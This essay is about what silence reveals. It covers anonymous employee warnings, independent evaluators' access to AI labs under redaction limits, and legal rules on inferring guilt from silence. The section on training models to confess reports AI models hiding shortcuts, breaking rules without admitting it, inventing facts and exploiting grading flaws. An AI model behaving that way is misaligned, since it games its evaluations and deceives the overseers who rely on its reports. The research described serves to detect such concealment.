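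Suppose each of 40 employees has a pair of digital keys, one public and one private. An employee who wants to publish a warning can sign it using her private key and the public keys of the other 39. Anybody can then check that one of the 40 signed the warning, but the signature itself doesn't reveal which one. She doesn't need the others' help or permission, and they may not know that she has used their public keys.

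The signature can't protect her if the message gives her away. If only three people knew about the skipped test, her manager has a one in three chance of guessing who wrote it, however large the ring is. Her wording may narrow the suspects further. She also needs colleagues who have already published suitable keys, because suddenly asking for them would attract attention.

A ring signature proves that the writer belongs to the group, but it doesn't show readers whether her statement is true, and nobody can hold her responsible if it is false. With a basic ring signature, she could also sign ten warnings and look like ten worried employees. Later versions can show that two signatures came from the same person without identifying them.

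### Giving staff a place to object

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that a company mark the public statements it wants outsiders to rely on and let its staff annotate them anonymously. If the company marks the sentence "We finish every safety test before release", an employee who knows this is false can attach a correction.

Silence is stronger evidence than usual when readers know exactly which claim the staff could have corrected and that correcting it was easy. Suppose 20 employees know the truth, and each would independently correct a false statement with a probability of only 10%. All 20 would stay quiet about a false statement 12% of the time. If a true statement goes uncorrected 98% of the time, a reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the statement was false should lower that to about 3% after seeing no correction.

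If the staff don't trust the system, their silence provides little reassurance. If each employee had only a 1% chance of offering a correction, the same silence would lower the estimate only to about 17%. The company probably runs the software, so employees may reasonably wonder what it logs. A single rumour about a colleague who got caught could also silence them all.

The company also chooses which statements to mark, so it can mark only those that are safely true or write them too vaguely for anyone to correct. Readers should therefore ask why it hasn't marked the statement they care about most, as they would ask why a seller left a box of apples unlabelled. A mischievous employee can also undermine the system by adding false corrections, so the company needs a way to answer them without trying to identify the author.

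### What outside evaluators can say about secrets

An employee who explains why she is worried often has to reveal confidential information. An outside evaluator can sometimes avoid this by reading the confidential evidence and publishing only a judgement about it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read Anthropic's internal report on the risk that its models might act against people's wishes, and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, the nonprofit that Barnes founded. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but wrote that examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learn that the missing examples reflected badly on the monitoring, but nothing that would help someone evade it.

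Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR said so at the top. If evaluators always include such a statement, readers can notice when it is missing, as with a warrant canary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

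On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced broader access for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so instead of publishing it, the company lets evaluators see it and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

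Anthropic soon used that power extensively. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate as about twice the earlier rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Because of METR's disclosures, readers know that they can't check the estimate and know roughly what evidence is missing.

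An evaluator who has seen both versions of a document can also catch a public statement that is accurate but unhelpful. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. However, Anthropic also said in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

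OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can have confidential information redacted and can ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details one of these agreements, which the table compares with METR's two arrangements at Anthropic.

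| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company block publication? | Yes | No | It can block results about internal-only models |
| What can it redact? | Any part | Any non-public information | It can request redactions of non-public information |
| What can the evaluator disclose about limits? | It reported that there were no redactions | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

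Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released. If it found something alarming in one of them, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would hear about it, because the committee gets the complete findings, but the public would not. So Transluce's public silence about internal models will not be evidence that they are safe.

A delay can also look like silence. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so readers shouldn't conclude anything if there is no report by the end of January. Evaluators could make delays easier to interpret by announcing when they submit a report to the company.

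The right to describe the limits of an evaluation has already proved useful. Apollo Research planned to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's agreed right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But if Apollo had been unable to mention the dispute, outsiders might have taken a clean report on a small part of the training as reassurance about all of it.

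NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes other critics who thought the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promises. Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, made the same criticism but welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to allow them.

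Evaluators can also be punished for speaking. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also reported that, partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This is some evidence that METR will say unwelcome things, but an evaluator's criticism still deserves more weight than its praise.

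### Training models to confess

AI systems are another possible source of disclosures. When Google accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method intended to make honesty easier than dishonesty.

The model first answers a question or carries out a task as usual. It is then asked for a separate *confession* that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. During training, the main answer and the confession get separate rewards, and the confession's reward depends only on its honesty. If the model cheats on a test and admits it, the admission is rewarded and doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding the cheating.

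The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions and exploiting flaws in the grading. When the model lied or left out its faults in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. On average across the tests, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

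That figure may be less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it hid 22% of its misbehaviour; if it misbehaved in half of them, it hid about 9%. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases and also falsely confessed in 5% of the cases where it behaved well, a confession that admitted nothing would lower the chance of misbehaviour from 20% to about 5.5%. That is useful evidence, but too weak to rely on alone where a mistake would be dangerous.

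Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour, and a model that hasn't noticed its own mistake can't confess to it. The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to get a good honesty score. That seems likely when the misbehaviour is blatant and the scorer can check it, but less certain when a capable model can write a convincing false confession.

The developer also has to keep to the agreement and not mark down answers that a model has confessed to faking. Otherwise, the model again has a reason to hide the faking. The developer can still use the confessions to find and repair badly designed training tasks.

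## Using the inference without harming the speaker

Suppose a reporter asks the researcher who wrote the farewell post whether her old company skipped a safety test, and she replies that she can't discuss it. The reporter's paper runs the headline "Former safety researcher refuses to deny skipped test". Most readers will conclude that the company skipped the test. She already stood to lose two million dollars under her contract if she spoke, and now she also looks as if she covered up a danger.

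If she expects that kind of headline, every possible answer costs her something. She breaks her contract if she reports a skipped test, lies if she denies one, and looks guilty if she refuses to answer. The company may punish the refusal too. Its lawyers could argue that "I can't discuss it" was a hint, and next year's contract might require departing staff to say that they have no concerns. (South African police objected to blank spaces in newspapers for much the same reason.)

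The inference can do this damage even when it is correct, and it can also make the reporter's other evidence unreliable. Suppose she asks 100 people who have left similar companies whether their company skipped a test. Twenty know that it did, and the other 80 know that it didn't. As long as nobody thinks badly of a refusal, 18 of the 20 refuse to answer and 2 falsely say no. Of the 80, 20 refuse and 60 truthfully say no, so about 3% of the denials (2 of 62) are false.

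Once newspapers start to print refusals as confessions, people avoid refusing to answer. If 12 of the 20 people who would be lying if they said no now say it, along with 75 of the 80 who would be telling the truth, about 14% of the denials are false.

Refusals were some evidence of a skipped test even before the newspapers changed their habits, since 18 of the 38 came from people who knew about one. The reporter could reasonably have raised her own estimate and looked for documents. The harm came from publishing the refusals as if they were answers. Courts similarly have to distinguish what a juror may privately suspect from what a prosecutor may use.

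### When courts let silence count

The US Supreme Court case *Griffin v. California* (1965) concerned a man who did not testify about his guilt at his murder trial. The prosecutor told the jury that the victim "can't tell you her side of the story. The defendant won't." The judge told the jurors that if the defendant failed to explain evidence he could be expected to explain, they could treat that as a sign that the evidence was true. They convicted him, and he received a death sentence.

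The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The majority called such comments "a penalty imposed by courts for exercising a constitutional privilege". That privilege is the Fifth Amendment's protection against being forced to testify against oneself. The majority also pointed out that innocent people have reasons to stay silent. A nervous person may make a terrible witness, and a defendant with old convictions may fear that the jury will hear about them if he testifies.

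The judges knew that jurors would wonder about a silent defendant anyway. They objected to a court that "solemnizes the silence of the accused into evidence against him". A newspaper can similarly turn a former employee's silence into evidence against them by putting it in a headline.

Two justices dissented in *Griffin*. One of them, Justice Stewart, thought the majority had defined compulsion too broadly, since the courts that prompted the Fifth Amendment could imprison, banish or mutilate people who refused to answer. *Is Silence Golden?* (2023), a law review article, calls *Griffin* a weak opinion that reached the correct result. Stewart's objection has less force for a former employee with unsold shares, because the people who interpret her silence can cost her a great deal of money.

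American law gives more room to count silence against people outside criminal trials. In the US Supreme Court's *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), officials at a Rhode Island prison had accused an inmate of inciting a disturbance. They told him that he could stay silent at his disciplinary hearing but that they would hold his silence against him. He said nothing, and they put him in punitive segregation for 30 days. The Court allowed this, partly because the prison's rules required substantial evidence and officials could not find him guilty on silence alone. It noted that the Fifth Amendment also lets courts count silence against parties to civil cases who refuse to answer the evidence against them.

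English law lets criminal courts draw inferences from silence, but only under certain conditions. Section 34 of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* applies when a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he didn't mention to the police, although it was reasonable to expect him to. The court may then draw "such inferences from the failure as appear proper". For example, if a man says nothing in the police station and produces an alibi at trial, the court may suspect that he made it up in between. But a court can't use section 34 against a defendant if the police questioned him in custody without giving him a chance to consult a solicitor.

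The Crown Prosecution Service's *Adverse Inferences*, its guidance for prosecutors, stresses that declining to answer doesn't by itself trigger section 34, and that nobody may be convicted on an adverse inference alone. The guidance also describes appeals that depended on what the suspect could fairly have been expected to say. In one, officers had asked a man about the wrong date, so the jury should not have counted his failure to say more against him. If the police tell a solicitor almost nothing about the case, the solicitor may have a good reason to advise silence. A defendant who attributes his silence to his lawyer's advice must have genuinely and reasonably relied on it.

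### Why an innocent suspect might want guilty ones to stay silent

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that only the guilty benefit from a right to silence, because innocent people want to explain themselves. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, accept that innocent suspects usually talk, but argue that the right still helps them because guilty suspects use it.

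A guilty suspect who can't safely stay silent has a strong reason to invent an innocent story. Jurors know this, so they discount every story that nobody can check, including the true ones. Seidmann and Stein compare the problem to a used-car market, in which the owner of a good car can't get a fair price because the owners of bad cars make the same promises. If jurors may not hold silence against a suspect, many guilty suspects will stay silent rather than tell a lie that the police might expose, so the stories that suspects do tell are more likely to be true.

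Suppose, for example, that 100 suspects won't confess and can't prove their accounts, and that 40 are innocent and 60 are guilty. Without a right to silence, all 60 guilty suspects lie and the police expose a third of the lies. That leaves 40 false stories and 40 true ones, so a juror should give an unexposed story a 50% chance of being true. With the right, suppose 45 of the guilty suspects stay silent and 15 lie. If the police again expose a third of the lies, 10 false stories and 40 true ones remain, and the chance that an unexposed story is true rises to 80%.

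Bibas (2003) replies in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty* that real suspects don't behave like this. In one American study he cites, about 12% of suspects invoked the right, 42% incriminated themselves and 46% denied guilt or said nothing incriminating. Suspects have reasons to talk, because confessing can bring a lighter sentence and a successful lie can send the police after somebody else. By those figures, about 21 of every 100 suspects who don't confess stay silent. If all 21 in the example are guilty, the other 39 guilty suspects lie and 26 of their lies survive. A surviving story would then have about a 61% chance of being true. The right would still help the innocent, but much less than the theory suggests.

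Van Kessel (2002) adds in *Quieting the Guilty and Acquitting the Innocent* that many guilty suspects lie badly. Police officers often prefer a false story to silence because they can investigate it and use it against the suspect. If most lies fail, they do little harm to the credibility of honest people, and a right to silence mainly saves the guilty from exposing themselves.

The best evidence for Seidmann and Stein's theory comes from surveys of the same English police stations before and after the 1994 Act. The share of suspects who refused to answer any questions fell from 10% to 6%, while the share who confessed stayed at about 55%. Suspects who gave up silence therefore seem to have offered explanations rather than confessions, as the theory predicts, though the surveys can't show how many of the explanations were lies. In *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, Seidmann (2005) argues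 that the best data contradict the competing models but not his own.

The conviction rate didn't change either. This doesn't fit the theory well, since Seidmann and Stein expect a right to silence to reduce convictions. But the fall in silence may have been too small to have a visible effect. Van Kessel also warns against applying the English results to America, where suspects rarely have a lawyer present during police questioning. In a later article with the same main title, *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, Stein (2008) defends the theory against its critics on empirical and methodological grounds.

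Innocent people may also want to stay silent. Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, models suspects who fear that other evidence will contradict an honest statement, perhaps because they misremember a time or a place. Silence is safer for them, which helps explain why some suspects still stayed silent after the 1994 Act. Leshem accepts that protecting them makes jury decisions less accurate overall, because jurors must ignore silence.

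A former employee may refuse to talk to a reporter only because she no longer has her notes and could misremember details. If she says her team finished a test in March and the records show that it finished in April, the company can call her a liar.

### What carries over to employees and companies

Seidmann and Stein's main point applies to former employees, even though they are not on trial and no rule stops the public from drawing conclusions from what they leave out. If people can refuse to answer without looking guilty, they have less reason to give false reassurance, so honest reassurance is more credible.

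That protection depends on trust. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) presents a model in which a right to silence changes how often defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, the guilty still claim to be innocent. An employee can't tell in advance which reporters will treat her refusal fairly, so a single hostile headline may persuade her colleagues to say something bland and false to everyone.

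The English conditions are also useful outside court. Before counting a silence against anyone, an observer should check that somebody asked the question, that it concerned the right event, and that the person had reason to know the answer. Even then, the person may have stayed silent because a lawyer advised it. The observer should use the silence to support other evidence rather than replace it.

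The strict rule in *Griffin* works less well outside criminal trials. Seidmann and Stein defend it for those trials because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In civil cases, they consider it equally bad to wrongly take a dollar from either side, and they accept that silence may count as evidence. A regulator who asks a company for its test records because several former staff were evasive risks wasting a few days' work. A reporter who implies that one of them hid a danger could end that person's career, which calls for something closer to the criminal standard.

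Companies deserve less protection than their employees. If a company could publish a reassuring test result but refuses, it resembles a party to a civil case that won't respond to the evidence, and observers can count the refusal against it. A company under a secret order is an exception because it, too, can be punished for speaking.

The criminal analogy is also misleading about whom the inference harms. If a jury correctly infers guilt from a suspect's silence, the person punished is the one who did wrong. But a researcher's silence raises questions about her company's conduct, and the company can punish her for it even when the inference is correct.

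The law on employees who refuse to answer gives little help to an AI company employee who won't answer questions about her employer. In *Baxter*, the Supreme Court distinguished the inmate's case from earlier ones in which it had struck down state rules that dismissed public employees, or barred contractors from public work, for refusing to give up the Fifth Amendment privilege. It had struck down those rules because the states were using economic threats to compel testimony. But the Fifth Amendment doesn't restrict a private AI company, and it protects people from incriminating themselves, not from questions about their employer.

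### Refusing every question of one kind

A bound speaker can protect herself by refusing every question of a certain kind, including those with harmless answers, as agencies do with Glomar replies.

Suppose reporters ask the researcher about 50 product launches, one at a time. The company skipped a required test before 5 of them and finished the tests before the other 45. The table compares two policies.

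| What happened | She refuses only when the answer is bad | She always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Test skipped (5 launches) | 5 refusals | 5 refusals |
| Test finished (45 launches) | 45 answers, no refusals | 45 refusals |

Under the first policy, her refusals reveal all 5 skipped tests, and the company could fairly say she told everyone. Under the second, she refuses every time in both rows, so a refusal leaves the chance of a skipped test at 10%.

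This means she withholds 45 true and useful answers. Customers who worried about those launches stay worried, even though the company had earned the right to reassure them. Reporters may also waste time chasing rumours she could have ended with one word.

Even a kind exception makes her later refusals more revealing. Suppose a false rumour about one launch is frightening hospitals that use the product, and she says that her team did finish that test. Readers now know that she will sometimes correct a false rumour. If they think there is a 50% chance that she would correct the next one, her next refusal raises their estimate of the chance that her team skipped a test from 10% to about 18%. If they are sure that she would correct it, her refusal raises their estimate to 100%.

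She can limit the downsides by carefully choosing the class of questions she declines. She should define it by subject rather than by answer, and include plenty of questions she would have been happy to answer. "I don't discuss unpublished testing at any company where I've worked" meets that standard and leaves her free to talk about published safety plans. "I don't discuss the March test" protects almost nothing. Timing also matters, because a policy she announces the morning after a rumour appears looks like a response to it. If she wants an exception for emergencies, she should ask the company to make the statement, so that her own record stays the same.

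The policy suits someone who can't safely answer. Someone who knows of a serious danger and is free to speak shouldn't adopt it out of solidarity with colleagues who aren't, since she may be the only person who can give the warning.

### What to do before acting on a silence

A reporter, regulator or colleague who suspects that a silence means something can work through four steps.

1. **Ask whoever imposed the restriction to lift it.** The *Baxter* judges assumed that a state which wanted an inmate's testimony would first promise not to use it to prosecute him. If he still refused, it could draw whatever conclusion the circumstances justified. The equivalent for a company is a written release that covers the question and protects the speaker's shares. The request should cover all former staff, since asking about one person would reveal that somebody had approached her. The company's reply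 is evidence too. If 90% of companies with a hidden problem would refuse, and 60% of companies without one, a refusal raises a 20% estimate to about 27%.

2. **Look for a free speaker or a document.** A former contractor may have seen the same test and signed nothing. A regulator with the power to demand records should use it on the company, so that no employee has to hint. A colleague usually has fewer options, but can check whether a shared calendar or test log settles the question, provided that they have permission to see it. They can then take the evidence to one of the safer reporting channels without mentioning whose silence made them curious.

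3. **Write down the inference with its probability and its rivals.** A regulator's note might read, "We put the chance of a skipped test at 27%, up from 20%, because the company refused to release its staff. Legal caution could also explain the refusal." Someone who can't give a number should at least say whether the silence moved their view a little or a lot. The rival explanations belong in the same paragraph as the inference, because people who quote it may leave out the next page.

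4. **Don't name a person whose silence is the only evidence.** Leaving out her name is not enough if the article mentions "one of the three engineers who ran the test". The same care applies to the names missing from a public list of people who are free to speak, like the one for OpenAI.

A reporter who has followed these steps and found nothing more could still publish this:

> We asked 12 former members of the safety team whether the company finished the March test. None of them answered. The company forbids some former staff to criticise it and refused our request to lift the ban. Their silence therefore does not show whether the company finished the test.

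The paragraph puts the pressure on the company, which could release the staff or publish the test record. It also doesn't single anyone out, though with a team of 12, the reporter should check that no member objects to the description.

A reporter can, however, name a chief executive who refuses to answer a precise question, because chief executives speak for the company and can usually change the restriction. The reporter should still describe the response only as a refusal.

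### The reply that caution rewards companies that buy silence

A critic could say that this restraint helps companies that pay their staff not to speak, because when reporters decline to draw conclusions from the silence, the public hears nothing. On this view, observers should treat every bought silence as an admission, so that silence is no longer worth buying.

The critic is right about reporters who omit both the restriction and the inference. An article that says only "former staff declined to comment" lets the company present them as content. In the earlier example, an insider's silence lowered a 20% estimate to 9.5% if she was free to speak, but only to 19.7% if she was bound. Reporters who publish the clause therefore remove nearly all the reassurance the company wanted from the silence, and they can do so without accusing the person who signed it.

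Going further and treating silence as an admission would make the former staff who signed the contracts look guilty first, and the company would suffer only if enough readers blamed it too. It would also hurt careful companies that used the same standard contract as careless ones. A better way to discourage companies from silencing former staff is to ask each company publicly, and more than once, to release them from the contract, and to count a refusal against the company.

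Some true stories will still come out late, or not at all. A reporter may correctly infer from a frightened engineer's pause that a product is unsafe, but fail to find a document that confirms it and have to hold the story while people keep using the product. If the danger is serious enough, she can publish the question and the company's refusal to answer it, or take her suspicion to a regulator who can demand the records. Neither is as effective as quoting a witness. But if she reports the pause and the company traces it to the engineer, the engineer will be punished, and other engineers will be less likely to talk to her.
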